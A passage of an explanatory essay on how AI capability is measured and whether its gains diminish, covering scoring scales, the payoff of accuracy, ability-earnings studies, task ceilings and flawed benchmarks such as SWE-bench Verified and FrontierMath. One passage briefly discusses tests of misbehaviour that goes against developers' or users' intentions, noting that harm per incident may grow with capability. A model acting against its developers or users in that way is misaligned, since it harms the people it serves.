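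|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 11 hours | 1.3 hours | 89% | 56% |
| 2031 | 1,325 hours | 18 hours | 99.8% | 92% |
| 2035 | about 154,000 hours | 248 hours | 99.997% | 99.1% |

The gap in horizons widens from about ten hours to many years of working time, while the gap in success on one-hour tasks falls from 33 points to less than one. Fogelson and colleagues call these curves stylised estimates, not forecasts. In May 2026, METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours, which is already ahead of the curves.

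The theorem guarantees that the gap on one-hour tasks eventually narrows, so seeing it narrow would be little evidence that the poorer developer's models had become as able in other respects. The theorem also doesn't establish when the gap will close. On a meek measure, the gap widens before it closes, and it can stay wide for years. The theorem also assumes that compute keeps growing and that at least some of the progress in chips and algorithms reaches everyone.

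Returns also depend on the type of compute. Fogelson and colleagues note that Elo ratings in board games rise steadily with the logarithm of training compute but eventually level off when a fixed system gets more time to think. Time horizons have so far also shown sharply diminishing returns to extra thinking. Gains can therefore level off even on a scale with no upper limit, and the same measure can rise much more with one input than with another.

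### Measures that reach infinity

Other scales have the opposite effect and make steady improvement look like acceleration. Engineers often measure reliability by the average time between failures. Suppose a system gets 95% of its tasks right and improves by one percentage point a year. It fails once in 20 tasks at first, then once in 25, 33, 50 and 100, and in the fifth year it stops failing. The average number of tasks between failures grows faster each year until it becomes infinite, even though accuracy rises in a straight line to 100%.

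Time between failures becomes infinite when accuracy reaches 100%, although nothing infinite happens to the system itself. Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, a term from physics for an infinity that comes from the way something is measured and disappears under a different measure. For example, the first mathematical description of a black hole contained infinite values at its edge, which physicists later traced to the choice of coordinates.

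He thinks METR's time horizon is somewhat like a time between failures. A model with an infinite time horizon could do the kinds of task in METR's collection with perfect reliability at any length. It might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning, and another system might solve much harder problems with less computing power.

Ord groups measures by calling two of them *similar* if either one growing without limit implies that the other does too. Any quantity is similar to its logarithm, so Bradley–Terry strengths are similar to Elo ratings, which are logarithmic. Accuracy and time between failures are not similar, because accuracy cannot exceed 100% while time between failures can grow without limit. If two measures are similar, either both reach infinity within a finite time or neither does, which is what Ord needs to determine for his study of self-improving AI.

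Similar measures can disagree on whether returns diminish. A quantity, its logarithm and the logarithm of its logarithm are all similar, but when the quantity grows exponentially, the first logarithm grows linearly and the second grows more and more slowly. Similar measures can also be of different types in the other classification, since log *C* is mighty and log log log *C* is meek. Grouping measures by similarity prevents confusion about infinities but does not affect the argument about shrinking gains.

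### Whether any scale is the natural one

The most popular candidate for a natural scale is the logarithm of effective compute. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Three Observations* (2025) that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". On this scale, every tenfold increase in resources counts as the same amount of progress.

Some evidence supports using the logarithm of compute as a scale for ability. Fogelson and colleagues cite two studies in which test scores followed an S-shaped curve against this logarithm, and an index built from many benchmarks also rises roughly in line with it. Supporters on internet forums argue that the scale makes the curves simpler. Plotted against compute itself, the curves are lopsided and their widths differ enormously from test to test, but plotted against its logarithm they are symmetrical and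 most are roughly similar in width. Psychologists place people on a comparable scale, on which the chance of answering a given question correctly follows a logistic curve.

Critics on the same forums reply that people build this shape into the tests. Nobody publishes a test that current models have mastered, so scores start low. Designers also mix easy and hard questions so that a test stays useful for longer. Once a model answers most of the questions correctly, little room for improvement remains. On this view, the curves would look much the same however fast AI was improving.

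This reply can also explain the similar widths. Effective compute has grown roughly tenfold a year, so each year corresponds to one unit on the logarithmic scale. If designers aim for tests that stay useful for a year or two, the curves will be one or two units wide, whatever the underlying relationship between compute and ability.

This argument is less convincing against results that don't depend on when a test came out. Researchers can give one fixed set of questions to models trained with different amounts of compute and plot the scores directly. The derivation from scaling laws doesn't depend on test design either. It supports using the logarithm of compute as the scale, but not quite the symmetrical curve that supporters find elegant. The formula *e*^−*LT* gives a Gompertz curve, an S-shape that is steepest at a score of about 37% and takes longer to level off than it took to rise.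 The derivation also assumes that whether a model gets one token right is independent of whether it gets the others right. The running-total experiment shows that this kind of assumption can fail badly for the steps of a longer task.

Even a perfect fit wouldn't settle which scale to use. A smooth curve shows that a scale is convenient for predicting scores, but equal distances on that scale might still not be equal amounts of ability. Fogelson and colleagues observe that researchers usually choose a measure because it ranks models correctly, whether or not the sizes of the gaps mean anything. Fogelson and colleagues would choose the scale based on what its user values, which is a separate question from how able a system is.

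Measuring capability by the logarithm of compute also changes where the diminishing returns appear. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute moves a model one step along a logistic curve, from 50% to 73% and then to 88%. On the logarithmic scale the two steps are equal, and they bring 23 and 15 points. If capability means compute itself, with the starting amount as one unit, the first step adds 9 units and the second adds 90, so the gain per unit falls from about 2.6 points to less than 0.2. A writer who uses compute will therefore report steeply diminishing returns to intelligence, while one who uses its logarithm will report much milder ones and attribute the rest to the growing amount of compute that each step in intelligence requires.

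## What a higher score is worth

Smaller gains in a score mean smaller gains in value only if each point is worth the same as the last. People who argue from bounded scores seldom state this premise. Fogelson and colleagues test it with two software engineers who use the same coding agents. One has to check the code each time an agent completes work that would take a human a few hours, and wants it to be right at each check. The other wants to hand over the longest job that an agent can finish with a tolerable risk of failure.

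Suppose new agents raise accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% and then to 99.99%. For the first engineer, who checks the work every ten steps, the chance that all ten steps are correct rises from 90.4% to 99.0% and then to 99.9%, so the second upgrade is worth about a tenth as much as the first. By the step formula, each upgrade makes the longest job that the other engineer can hand over about ten times as long. The first engineer will soon see little reason to pay for a better agent, while the one with long jobs may value each upgrade more than the last.

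### The insurance argument

An internet forum contributor used an insurance example to argue that better prediction brings sharply diminishing returns in the real world, measuring returns in money because money can buy most other kinds of advantage. In the example, an insurer sells $1,000,000 of cover to a client who will pay at most $100,000 for it. As the insurer's forecasts improve, it becomes more confident that the client won't make a claim.

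| Chance of a claim | Expected payout | Expected profit | Gain in profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $100,000 | $0 | – |
| 1% | $10,000 | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $99,000 | $9,000 |
| 0.01% | $100 | $99,900 | $900 |

Each row adds one nine of accuracy, and its gain is a tenth of the previous row's. The contributor expected other kinds of bets to give similar results.

The arithmetic is correct, but the example caps profit at $100,000 because it has only one client, who pays a fixed price. A real insurer with lower costs could also sell cheaper cover to more people. Suppose 1,000 people would pay $100,000 for the cover, another 10,000 would pay $10,000, and another 100,000 would pay $1,000, and the insurer charges each of them the most they would pay. If the chance of a claim is 1%, only the first group is profitable, and the total profit is $90 million. At 0.1% the second group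 becomes profitable too, and the total rises to $189 million. At 0.01% it is about $289 million, so each extra nine adds almost $100 million. These gains would be smaller if fewer people wanted cheap cover, so the returns to accuracy depend on the market as well as on the forecaster.

Another error in the example is the assumption that a better forecast makes a client safer. If one client in ten is going to make a claim, one in ten will still do so after the insurer buys a better forecasting system. If the insurer is well calibrated, meaning that clients it gives a 10% risk make claims 10% of the time, its forecasts must still average 10% across all its clients. As the forecasts improve, they fall towards zero for some clients and rise towards 100% for others, and the insurer makes money by refusing the second group.

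To see what this sorting is worth, take 1,000 clients, of whom 100 will claim and 900 won't. The insurer charges $100,000 and accepts everyone it judges to be safe. Suppose it misjudges the same share of each group.

| Share of clients misjudged | Safe clients insured | Future claimants insured | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 450 | 50 | $0 |
| 10% | 810 | 10 | $72 million |
| 1% | 891 | 1 | $88.2 million |
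| 0.1% | 899.1 | 0.1 | $89.82 million |

If *e* is the share misjudged, profit is $90 million × (1 − 2*e*). Cutting *e* from 10% to 1% adds $16.2 million, and cutting it from 1% to 0.1% adds $1.62 million. The contributor's conclusion therefore still holds after the correction, as long as the insurer has no competitors and the pool of clients is fixed.

Competition can make a small difference in accuracy worth much more. Suppose one insurer misjudges 0.1% of clients, its rival misjudges 1%, and their mistakes are independent. Both charge about $100,000, but the more accurate insurer is a dollar cheaper, so every client it accepts buys from it. The rival can sell only to people the first insurer has refused, nearly all of whom will claim. On average it accepts about one safe client and one claimant. It collects about $189,000, pays out about $999,000, and loses $810,000. With the same forecasts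 and no competitor, it would have made $88.2 million.

The rival could respond by cutting its price. If it were cheaper, it would insure 891 safe clients and one claimant, and would break even at about $1,121 per client. The more accurate insurer breaks even at about $111, so it can charge just under $1,121 and keep the market. It then makes only about $0.9 million, and the clients keep nearly all of the savings. If both insurers later add another nine to their accuracy, the same relative lead is worth about $90,000. A small lead in accuracy can therefore decide who stays in business even if it is worth little money. It is worth tens of millions only if the rival gives up and prices rise again.

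### Four kinds of payoff

The next table compares the four systems from the previous section, with success rates from 90% to 99.99%, on four different jobs.

| Success rate | Letters sorted correctly out of 10,000 | Meets a safety rule of 99.5% | Chance that a 100-step proof has no errors | Wins a contract against a rival at 99.95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9,000 | No | 0.003% | No |
| 99% | 9,900 | No | 37% | No |
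| 99.9% | 9,990 | Yes | 90% | No |
| 99.99% | 9,999 | Yes | 99% | Yes |

Sorting letters has a *proportional* payoff, because each correctly sorted letter is worth as much as any other. It is the only one of the four jobs where gains in value shrink in proportion to gains in score. Even here, the total value can keep growing if the number of letters does.

The safety rule creates a threshold, and only the improvement that crosses it has any value. Fogelson and colleagues think some dangerous capabilities are like this. Once a model can reliably help someone reproduce a software vulnerability, or guide a novice through the key steps of making a biological weapon, most of the harm may already be possible, and further improvement may matter much less than crossing the threshold did. If chips and algorithms keep improving for everyone, developers with small budgets may eventually cross it too.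 Other parts of the danger, such as how many targets an attacker can reach or how quickly, may have no threshold. The outcome may also depend on how well the defenders do.

The proof is a *long chain*, in which one failure spoils the whole. The second system adds 37 percentage points, the third 54 and the fourth about 9, so the gains rise before they fall. A proof of 10,000 steps would be almost hopeless for the first three systems, but the fourth would have a 37% chance of getting it right. The value of further accuracy therefore depends on whether anyone needs longer chains. A fifth nine would greatly help a mathematician with a 10,000-step proof, but would be of little use if all their proofs had 100 steps.

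In a *contest*, only rank matters. Fogelson and colleagues give the extreme case of a government contract that goes to whichever model performs best. In the table, the fourth system wins the contract. It would lose if the rival improved to 99.995%, even though it would still sort letters as well as before. A developer that spends more can keep winning such contests even as its rivals' scores approach its own, because it may always be slightly ahead. If the buyer judges the two systems on a small sample of work, luck also affects the result. A tiny lead then raises the chance of winning only a little, so win rates or Elo ratings describe the expected reward better than rank does.

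In a contest, an improvement can be worth far more to the winner than to everyone else. If one developer's system sorts 99.99% of letters correctly and a rival's sorts 99.95%, the first developer can win the whole contract, but the buyer gets only four more correctly sorted letters in every 10,000. A developer's revenue can therefore be a poor guide to how useful its system's extra capability is.

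The value of a point can also change over time. Fogelson and colleagues discuss tests of misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that goes against what a model's developers or users intended. Such a test may report the share of tasks on which a model misbehaves, which must lie between 0% and 100%. But more capable models can do more damage each time they misbehave. If the share halves every year while the harm per incident triples, expected harm grows by half every year, even though the score keeps improving.

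### Earnings and intelligence

Some contributors to internet forums argue that intelligence must bring little extra power beyond a certain level, because the richest and most powerful people don't seem to be the most intelligent. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) reports a pattern in Sweden that looks like evidence for this.

The Swedish military used to test the cognitive ability of nearly every young man at 18 or 19, scoring it from 1 to 9. Keuschnigg and colleagues compared the scores of 59,387 men with their average wages over 11 years around the age of 40. Average ability rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then stayed level at about one standard deviation above the mean, which roughly one man in six exceeds. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in wages. The results for occupational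 prestige were similar but less pronounced. According to Linköping University (2023), the lead author's employer, differences in prestige between accountants, doctors, lawyers, professors, judges and members of parliament were unrelated to their cognitive abilities.

The study sorted men by wage and looked at their average ability, so it doesn't show that extra ability stops raising wages. To measure the returns to ability, one has to sort people by ability and look at their average wage, which can give very different results. A forum contributor illustrated this with a world that has ten people with an IQ of 190, all of whom reach the top of their profession, and ten million with an IQ of 145, each with a one in 100,000 chance of doing so. About 110 people reach the top, and about 100 of them have an IQ of 145, so the average IQ at the top is just over 149, even though a person with an IQ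 of 190 is 100,000 times as likely to get there.

*Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* attributes the plateau to family resources, luck and early success that leads to more success. It draws on a mathematical model by Denrell and Liu in which simulated people with different levels of skill go through repeated trials, and each success makes the next one more likely. Very skilled people still succeed often, but they are rare, and their results leave little room for luck to improve them. People of moderate skill are far more numerous, and the very lucky ones among them make up most of the extreme successes. If the model is right, a plateau among top earners is very weak evidence about whether the returns to ability diminish.

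*Monetary Valuation of Children's Cognitive Outcomes in Economic Evaluations* describes another Swedish study, which grouped men by test score. Earnings rose most steeply with ability in the lowest-scoring group, and at a lower, similar rate across the other groups. This suggests that returns diminish at the bottom of the range but not near the top.

The plateau itself is also uncertain. *Are the best-paying jobs with the highest prestige done by individuals* (2023) points out that the top 1% contains only about 590 men, some of whom may not have reached their peak earnings by their early forties. Wages also leave out business profits and royalties, which matter more for the very rich. About 15% of the men scored 8 or 9, so the scores could not distinguish fairly able men from extraordinary ones.

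In *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, Terviö (2023) repeated the analysis with Finnish conscripts born between 1962 and 1974 and found no plateau. The Finnish and Swedish curves looked almost the same for the bottom nine-tenths of earners, but the Finnish curve became steeper near the top. Men's average rank on the test rose by 8 percentiles between the 80th and 90th percentiles of earnings, and by another 12 between the 90th percentile and the top. Terviö also sorted the men by test score, as is needed to answer the question about returns. Their average rank in earnings rose almost in a straight line from the 15th to the 90th percentile of ability, and slightly faster after that.

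A finer measure of ability made little difference to the Finnish curve, so the nine-point scale probably doesn't explain the Swedish result. Terviö suggested that the two countries might distinguish earnings from capital income differently, or that some future top earners in Sweden might not have tried hard on the test. He had no evidence for either explanation and called the difference between the countries a mystery.

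*Steeper at the Top* (Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö, 2024) later extended the comparison to Norway, with more than 350,000 men in each country. The two countries had very similar curves, both steepest near the top. In *IQ matters more at the very top*, Cowen (2024) took this as support for a similar claim in a book he had co-written about talent. The top 1% of earners nevertheless scored only about one standard deviation higher than median earners, so most of them were not exceptionally intelligent by this measure.

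The Finnish and Norwegian results weaken the case for a general plateau, but they don't show how much of the extra pay comes from ability. Men with high scores may also have had richer parents or better schools. In Terviö's data, scores for traits such as self-confidence and leadership motivation followed nearly the same curve as the cognitive scores, and the two kinds of score were correlated, so some of the apparent return to intelligence may be due to personality.

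### Differences within the top 1%

If almost everyone in a group gets full marks on a test, the test can't show whether the differences between them matter. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth avoided this problem by giving children of about 13 the SAT, an American exam for university applicants. Children who would all have scored near the maximum on a test for their own age got widely different scores on the SAT. According to Vanderbilt University (2007), the study is following 5,000 of them for 50 years.

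An early follow-up compared the top and bottom quarters of a group who were all in the top 1% for their age in mathematics. Over ten years, the top quarter did clearly better on more than 90% of 37 educational measures, from test results to competitive awards. In *Contrasting Intellectual Patterns Predict Creativity in the Arts and Sciences*, Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2007) tracked 2,409 members of the top 1% for more than 25 years. They looked at each child's total score and the difference between the mathematical and verbal scores, and found that different patterns of ability at 13 went with different kinds of creative work in middle age.

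Medical Xpress (2016) reports on 259 people from a separate talent search at Duke University who had scored in the top 0.01% for their age. By age 40, 37% had earned doctorates, 7.5% were tenured professors and 9% held at least one patent. *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females* (2015), a 40-year follow-up of two broader groups, found that 4.1% had tenure at a major research university. The two tenure figures are not directly comparable, because the second leaves out professors at other institutions and comes from people who had about ten more years to get tenure.

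These studies are good evidence that differences in ability still matter above the top 1%, but much weaker evidence about whether the returns rise or fall. Someone in the top 0.01% is a hundred times rarer than someone in the top 1%, but we can't infer from that how much more able they are. The usual conversion to IQ points doesn't solve this problem, because test designers choose the scale so that scores follow a bell curve, and they have far too few people at the extremes to check the scale there.

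Talent searches exist partly to steer able children towards advanced courses, so some of the highest scorers may have done well because their scores got them more help. The choice of participants can also distort the results. Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008), for example, included only people whose final degrees they could document, which could hide differences in dropout rates between people of different abilities.

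Some of the outcomes are also prizes in contests. A university with one tenured post will appoint one person whether the candidates are good or brilliant, so a small difference in the quality of their research can gain a candidate a whole career. Patents are partly a race too, since only one inventor can own a given invention. If the runner-up would have made the same discovery a month later, the winner's extra ability brought it to the world one month sooner.

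## What sets the highest attainable score

A task's ceiling limits how much a more capable system can still gain on it. A ceiling can have five main causes, and what it would take to raise it depends on the cause.

| Cause | Example | What could raise the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in the outcome | Calling the roll of a fair die | Nothing, if the roll is truly random |
| Missing information | Diagnosing a patient from a written description | An examination or a blood test |
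| Limits on action | Playing chess without a queen against a strong opponent | Different rules or a weaker opponent |
| Limits on computation | Factorising a number with thousands of digits in an hour | More time, faster machines or a better method |
| Faults in the test | Answering an exam question whose marking key is wrong | Correcting the key |

A test's rules often limit computation. The research organisation Epoch AI restricts how much text a model may read and write on each problem in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI raised this limit tenfold in November 2025 because models were exceeding it more and more often, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. A model that needed more text than the old limit allowed couldn't score on a problem, even if it knew enough mathematics to solve it.

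We can check the table against Ord's list of six limits that might stop an AI system from becoming more intelligent. One is the limit of intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn some facts, could lose a game that started from a bad enough position, and might find some predictions intractable. These cases correspond to missing information, limits on action and limits on computation.

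Ord's limit on training data is also a case of missing information. Three more of his limits concern computation: the resources available, the type of hardware and the type of algorithm. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may be much worse than the best program for that chip. His last category, flaws inherited from the starting AI, is not in the table because it limits a particular system rather than a task. His list omits faulty tests because he asks how intelligent a system could become, not what it would score.

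### Uncertainty that remains

Irreducible uncertainty is what remains unknown about an outcome after the best possible use of the available information. Information theory measures it in bits. If an event has probability *p*, the uncertainty about whether it will happen is

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

This is 1 bit for a fair coin flip, 0.47 bits for an event with a 90% chance, and zero for a certainty.

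Let *Y* be the outcome and *X* the information available. H(*Y*) is the uncertainty about *Y* before *X* is known, and H(*Y*|*X*) is the uncertainty left afterwards, averaged over the possible values of *X*. The difference, I(*X*;*Y*) = H(*Y*) − H(*Y*|*X*), is the uncertainty that *X* removes. No predictor that has only *X* can remove more than that on average, however intelligent it is.

H(*Y*|*X*) is the same whether the uncertainty comes from chance or from missing information. A coin flip may be uncertain only because nobody measured how fast the coin was spinning, but it still counts as one bit, just as it would if the flip were random in principle. H(*Y*|*X*) also doesn't measure how much computation it takes to find *Y* from *X*. If *X* is the product of two enormous prime numbers and *Y* is the smaller of the two, then H(*Y*|*X*) is zero because only one answer fits, but today's computers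 couldn't find that answer by any known method.

### A hundred coins

A contributor to an internet forum used coins to show how little a large amount of information can be worth. Someone flips 100 fair coins, then flips one more coin whose chance of heads equals the share of heads among the first 100. If 53 of them came up heads, the last coin has a 53% chance of heads. *X* is the result of the first 100 flips and *Y* is the result of the last one.

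To someone who hasn't seen *X*, the last flip is as uncertain as any fair flip, so H(*Y*) is 1 bit. The hundred coins nearly always show between 40 and 60 heads, which makes the last coin almost fair, so knowing *X* barely helps to predict the flip. The forum post gives about 0.02 bits as the reduction in uncertainty, but the correct figure is about 0.007. If the last coin's chance of heads is ½ + *d*, the uncertainty is about 1 − 2.885*d*² bits. The average of *d*² is the variance of the share of heads, which is 0.25/100, or 0.0025, so the average reduction is 2.885 × 0.0025, or about 0.007 bits.

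The contributor compared this gain with how much a predictor must know to get it. Only the number of heads matters, not their order, and specifying that number takes about 4.4 bits on average. The contributor defined *predictive efficiency* as the uncertainty removed divided by the information needed to remove it, which is about 0.0017 with the corrected figure. The contributor suggested that archaeology and long-term political forecasting also have low predictive efficiency, so that experts learn a great deal but predict only slightly better, but gave no measurements for either field.

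Predictive efficiency is an average, but diminishing returns concern the gain from the next unit of knowledge. Suppose a predictor learns only whether heads or tails came up more often, with ties broken at random. That single bit removes about 0.0046 bits of uncertainty, more than 60% of what *X* can remove. Learning the exact count takes roughly 3.4 more bits and removes only another 0.0027. Returns to knowledge therefore diminish in this example, but the efficiency ratio alone doesn't show it. The ratio also doesn't measure effort, since counting to a hundred is easy.

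In the replies, another contributor objected that intelligence does very well on this task, because a system that always predicts 50/50 is already nearly optimal and can apply its intelligence to other tasks. This is a good reply to anyone who infers low returns to intelligence in general, but the contributor still accepts that there is almost nothing left to gain on the coins.

What counts as "nearly optimal" depends on the payoff. A predictor calling the last flip will be right 50% of the time without *X* and 54% of the time with it. A gambler betting on a long series of such flips at even odds would have no edge without counting the heads, but by counting them and always staking the best share of their money, they would typically double it about every 140 rounds.

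### More information and more freedom to act

The ceiling of 54% applies only to a predictor that sees the hundred coins and does nothing else. Suppose a high-speed film of the last coin leaving the hand lets the predictor call nine flips out of ten correctly. The table shows how the ceiling changes.

| What the predictor may do | Best rate of correct calls | Uncertainty left |
|---|---|---|
| Guess without seeing anything | 50% | 1 bit |
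| See the first 100 coins | 54% | 0.993 bits |
| Also film the last coin | 90% | 0.47 bits |
| Turn all the first 100 coins heads up before the count | 100% | 0 bits |

The film is a further source of information, *Z*. H(*Y*|*X*,*Z*) is never greater than H(*Y*|*X*), so an extra source lowers the average remaining uncertainty or leaves it unchanged. It can still raise uncertainty in individual cases. A doctor who interprets a test correctly may go from 99% sure that a patient is healthy to only 50% sure after a positive result, but the test can't raise the doctor's average uncertainty across all patients.

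A source that looks useless on its own may also be decisive when combined with another. Let *X* and *Z* be two independent fair coin flips, and let *Y* be whether they match. Knowing one flip leaves *Y* as uncertain as before, but knowing both determines it. A researcher who tested each source separately would conclude that neither was useful.

Extra information can also save work. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes a problem that no model had solved before OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro did. The model had apparently found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known the preprint existed.

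In the last row of the table, the predictor changes the outcome instead of forecasting it. H(*Y*|*X*) applies to a predictor that only observes, so it sets no limit on a system that can intervene. A fixed collection of medical records may leave a patient's illness uncertain no matter who reads it, but a doctor can order a scan, or give a treatment that makes one outcome much more likely. The ceiling on predicting from the records therefore may not apply to medical practice.

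No amount of intelligence can raise every ceiling, because some information is illegal to collect or no longer exists. An archaeologist, for example, can't interview people who died centuries ago. A sceptic can also object that adding information or changing the rules creates a different task. That objection is fair for an exam or a game, where somebody enforces the rules. It is less convincing for a goal such as curing a disease, because nobody decides in advance which measurements and experiments are allowed.

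### Plateaus in machine learning

Hestness and colleagues encountered the same problem in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), when they measured how errors fall as training data grows in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. They divided the learning curve into three stages. With very little data, a model does no better than guessing. Its errors then fall steadily, as a power of the amount of data. Finally, in what they called the *irreducible error region*, errors stop falling, either because the data don't contain enough information to decide the remaining cases or because some labels are wrong.

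They had seen this last stage only in toy problems, not in any of the four applications. Some of their smaller speech models did stop improving, but because of the models' size rather than the limit of the task. One with 1.7 million parameters levelled off at about 170 hours of recordings, and one with 6 million at about 860 hours, while a model with 87 million stayed close to the trend for longer.

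Hestness and colleagues warned that the two are hard to tell apart and suggested comparing models with people. If people make fewer mistakes with the same data, a model can probably improve. A model that already does as well as people may also have room to improve, because it could find patterns that people miss. They thought that getting below the irreducible error might require data that contains more information, which *Z* provides in the coin example.

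Later work kept the idea of a floor but found further reasons for plateaus. *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019) attributes the final plateau to randomness in the data. In *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021), however, errors also levelled off when networks learned from labels produced by another network. A perfect score was possible in principle, because the labelling network would reproduce all its own labels. The work attributes the plateau partly to "learning deficiency", meaning that training fails to find the best available solution.

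*Scaling Laws For Deep Learning Based Image Reconstruction* (2022) analyses a simplified version of recovering images from noisy measurements. Part of the error depends on the noise and never goes away, while the rest falls roughly as a power of the number of training examples. Suppose the permanent part is 2%, and the rest halves whenever the data grows tenfold. Total error might then fall from 10% to 6%, 4% and 3%, which looks like a slowdown, but subtracting the permanent part leaves 8%, 4%, 2% and 1%, a steady halving.

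Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, took the 2017 results to suggest that most AI applications were still far from the irreducible region. They describe this region as the point where a model can improve no further with the same training set and design, though a developer can change either. They also note that usefulness can level off before accuracy does. For example, a voice-controlled device that accepts only a fixed list of commands gains nothing from recognising rarer words.

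### Faulty questions

Errors in a benchmark can lower its ceiling far more than its designers expect. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks in which a model must fix a real bug in open-source software, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. By early 2026 progress had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task.

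They found serious flaws in 82 of these tasks (59.4%). In 49 of them, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One task's tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, so a working fix that used another name failed. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. One description covered a single fault, while its tests covered three. The other seven had miscellaneous problems.

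If no system could pass the 82 flawed tasks, the ceiling would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%, and the headroom above the best score would be less than three points rather than 19. Any flawed tasks among the 362 that the audit didn't cover could lower the ceiling further.

GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 flawed tasks that OpenAI had judged almost unsolvable. One required an option that the description didn't explicitly ask for, but the model's written reasoning included information about that option from the software's release notes. Every leading model that OpenAI examined could reproduce parts of some task descriptions or the original fixes. Memory gave the models another source of information, which raised the ceiling but made the score a worse measure of programming ability.

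The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* points out that OpenAI may have had a strategic interest in abandoning the test, because leaked answers can make rival models look better. This is a reason to treat its advice with caution, but the tasks are public, so others can check the flaws. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, and reports that leading models' success rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The slow progress on the older test was therefore probably not a general slowdown in programming ability, although OpenAI found some leaked solutions in the newer test too.

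FrontierMath had an even larger share of faulty questions. Epoch AI had estimated, after a second review of a random sample, that about one problem in 20 contained an error. In May 2026, it announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In June, it released a corrected version, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The table compares these corrections with the scores that OpenAI published for GPT-5.5 Pro on the uncorrected test.

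| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 (hardest) |
|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 300 | 50 |
| Problems corrected | 123 | 12 |
| Problems removed | 5 | 7 |
| Old ceiling, if no system could score on a faulty problem | 57% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro's score on the old version | 52.4% | 39.6% |

Under the assumption in the fourth row, GPT-5.5 Pro scored within five points of the ceiling on Tiers 1–3, but almost 48 points below the maximum. Epoch had earlier estimated that one problem in 20 had an error, which would have put the ceiling at about 95%. The true ceiling was probably between these two estimates, since a model might still get credit on a problem with a minor error.

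Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the corrections raised scores across the board but left the models in a similar order. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. Fable 5 was newer than GPT-5.5 Pro, so the corrections explain only part of the difference between their scores.

A faulty question can break the premise that more capability never lowers the score. Epoch AI found that one public FrontierMath problem was worded incorrectly, and that several models had correctly answered the question as written but gave an answer that didn't match the key. A system that misread the question and arrived at the key's answer would have scored higher.

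A system could get full marks on a lenient test while still making mistakes. *Every benchmark is broken* describes a set of programming problems whose public test cases let some incorrect solutions pass. A score near the maximum on such a test would be weak evidence that the system had little left to learn.

Marking can also go wrong when the questions are sound. In a study of another collection of mathematics problems, two AI judges marked the same answers, and human reviewers checked a sample of their disagreements on sound questions. One of the two judges was wrong in 96.4% of the sample. The judges disagreed more often on harder problems, which best distinguish the strongest systems.

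## Whether a ceiling can be known before it is reached

The claim that nobody knows how much there is to learn in a domain is strongest in this form:

1. A domain's ceiling depends on every useful pattern in the available information, including the patterns that nobody has found yet.
2. To say how much the undiscovered patterns would add to the score, one must know roughly what they are.
3. Anyone who knew that would already have most of the knowledge in the domain.
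4. So nobody can tell how far the best system is from the ceiling until it has nearly got there.

An astronomer in 1600 couldn't have said how accurately anyone would ever predict the movements of the planets, because the answer depends on laws that Newton published in 1687.

The second premise is the doubtful one. We can know that a sealed box holds at most ten litres without knowing what is in it. Similarly, we can sometimes work out an upper bound on what can be gained in a domain without knowing what those gains would be.

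In an internet forum discussion of what an AI could do with existing scientific data, one contributor said that noise in the data sets a hard limit on what any system can extract, so going further would take new experiments. Another agreed that there was a limit but called it "extremely, extremely high", at least for a system with unlimited computing power.

The sceptic answered with the example of biology, where much of what people know is guesswork from coarse measurements and papers leave out most of the data from each experiment. Gene sequences are an exception because machines collected them systematically. The sceptic thought an AI would need large robotic laboratories to redo much of this work before it could do much better than people.

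Neither contributor measured anything. Calling the limit extremely high is also a stronger claim than saying nobody knows where it is. The sceptic has a similar problem, because judging how little the published record contains requires some idea of what an ideal reader could learn from it. The sceptic's argument is stronger for results that nobody recorded, which no reader can recover unless other data imply them. But robots could collect the missing data, so this argument is more about time and money than about a fixed ceiling.

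### Calculating a ceiling in advance

Sometimes a proof gives the limit. Suppose a program has to sort ten items and may only compare them two at a time. The items can start in 3,628,800 different orders. Each comparison has two possible results, so 21 comparisons can distinguish at most 2²¹, or 2,097,152, orders. Every method, including those not yet invented, therefore needs at least 22 comparisons in the worst case.

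A proved limit may still allow better performance than is possible. Counting the possible orderings of 12 items shows that sorting them by comparing pairs takes at least 29 comparisons, but a computer search has shown that 30 are necessary. The proof also applies only to methods that rely on comparisons. A program that can read the items as numbers can sort them without comparing pairs.

Solved games also have a known ceiling. In draughts, for example, perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. The same is true of outcomes that depend on a known source of chance. Nobody can correctly predict the roll of a fair die more than one time in six on average.

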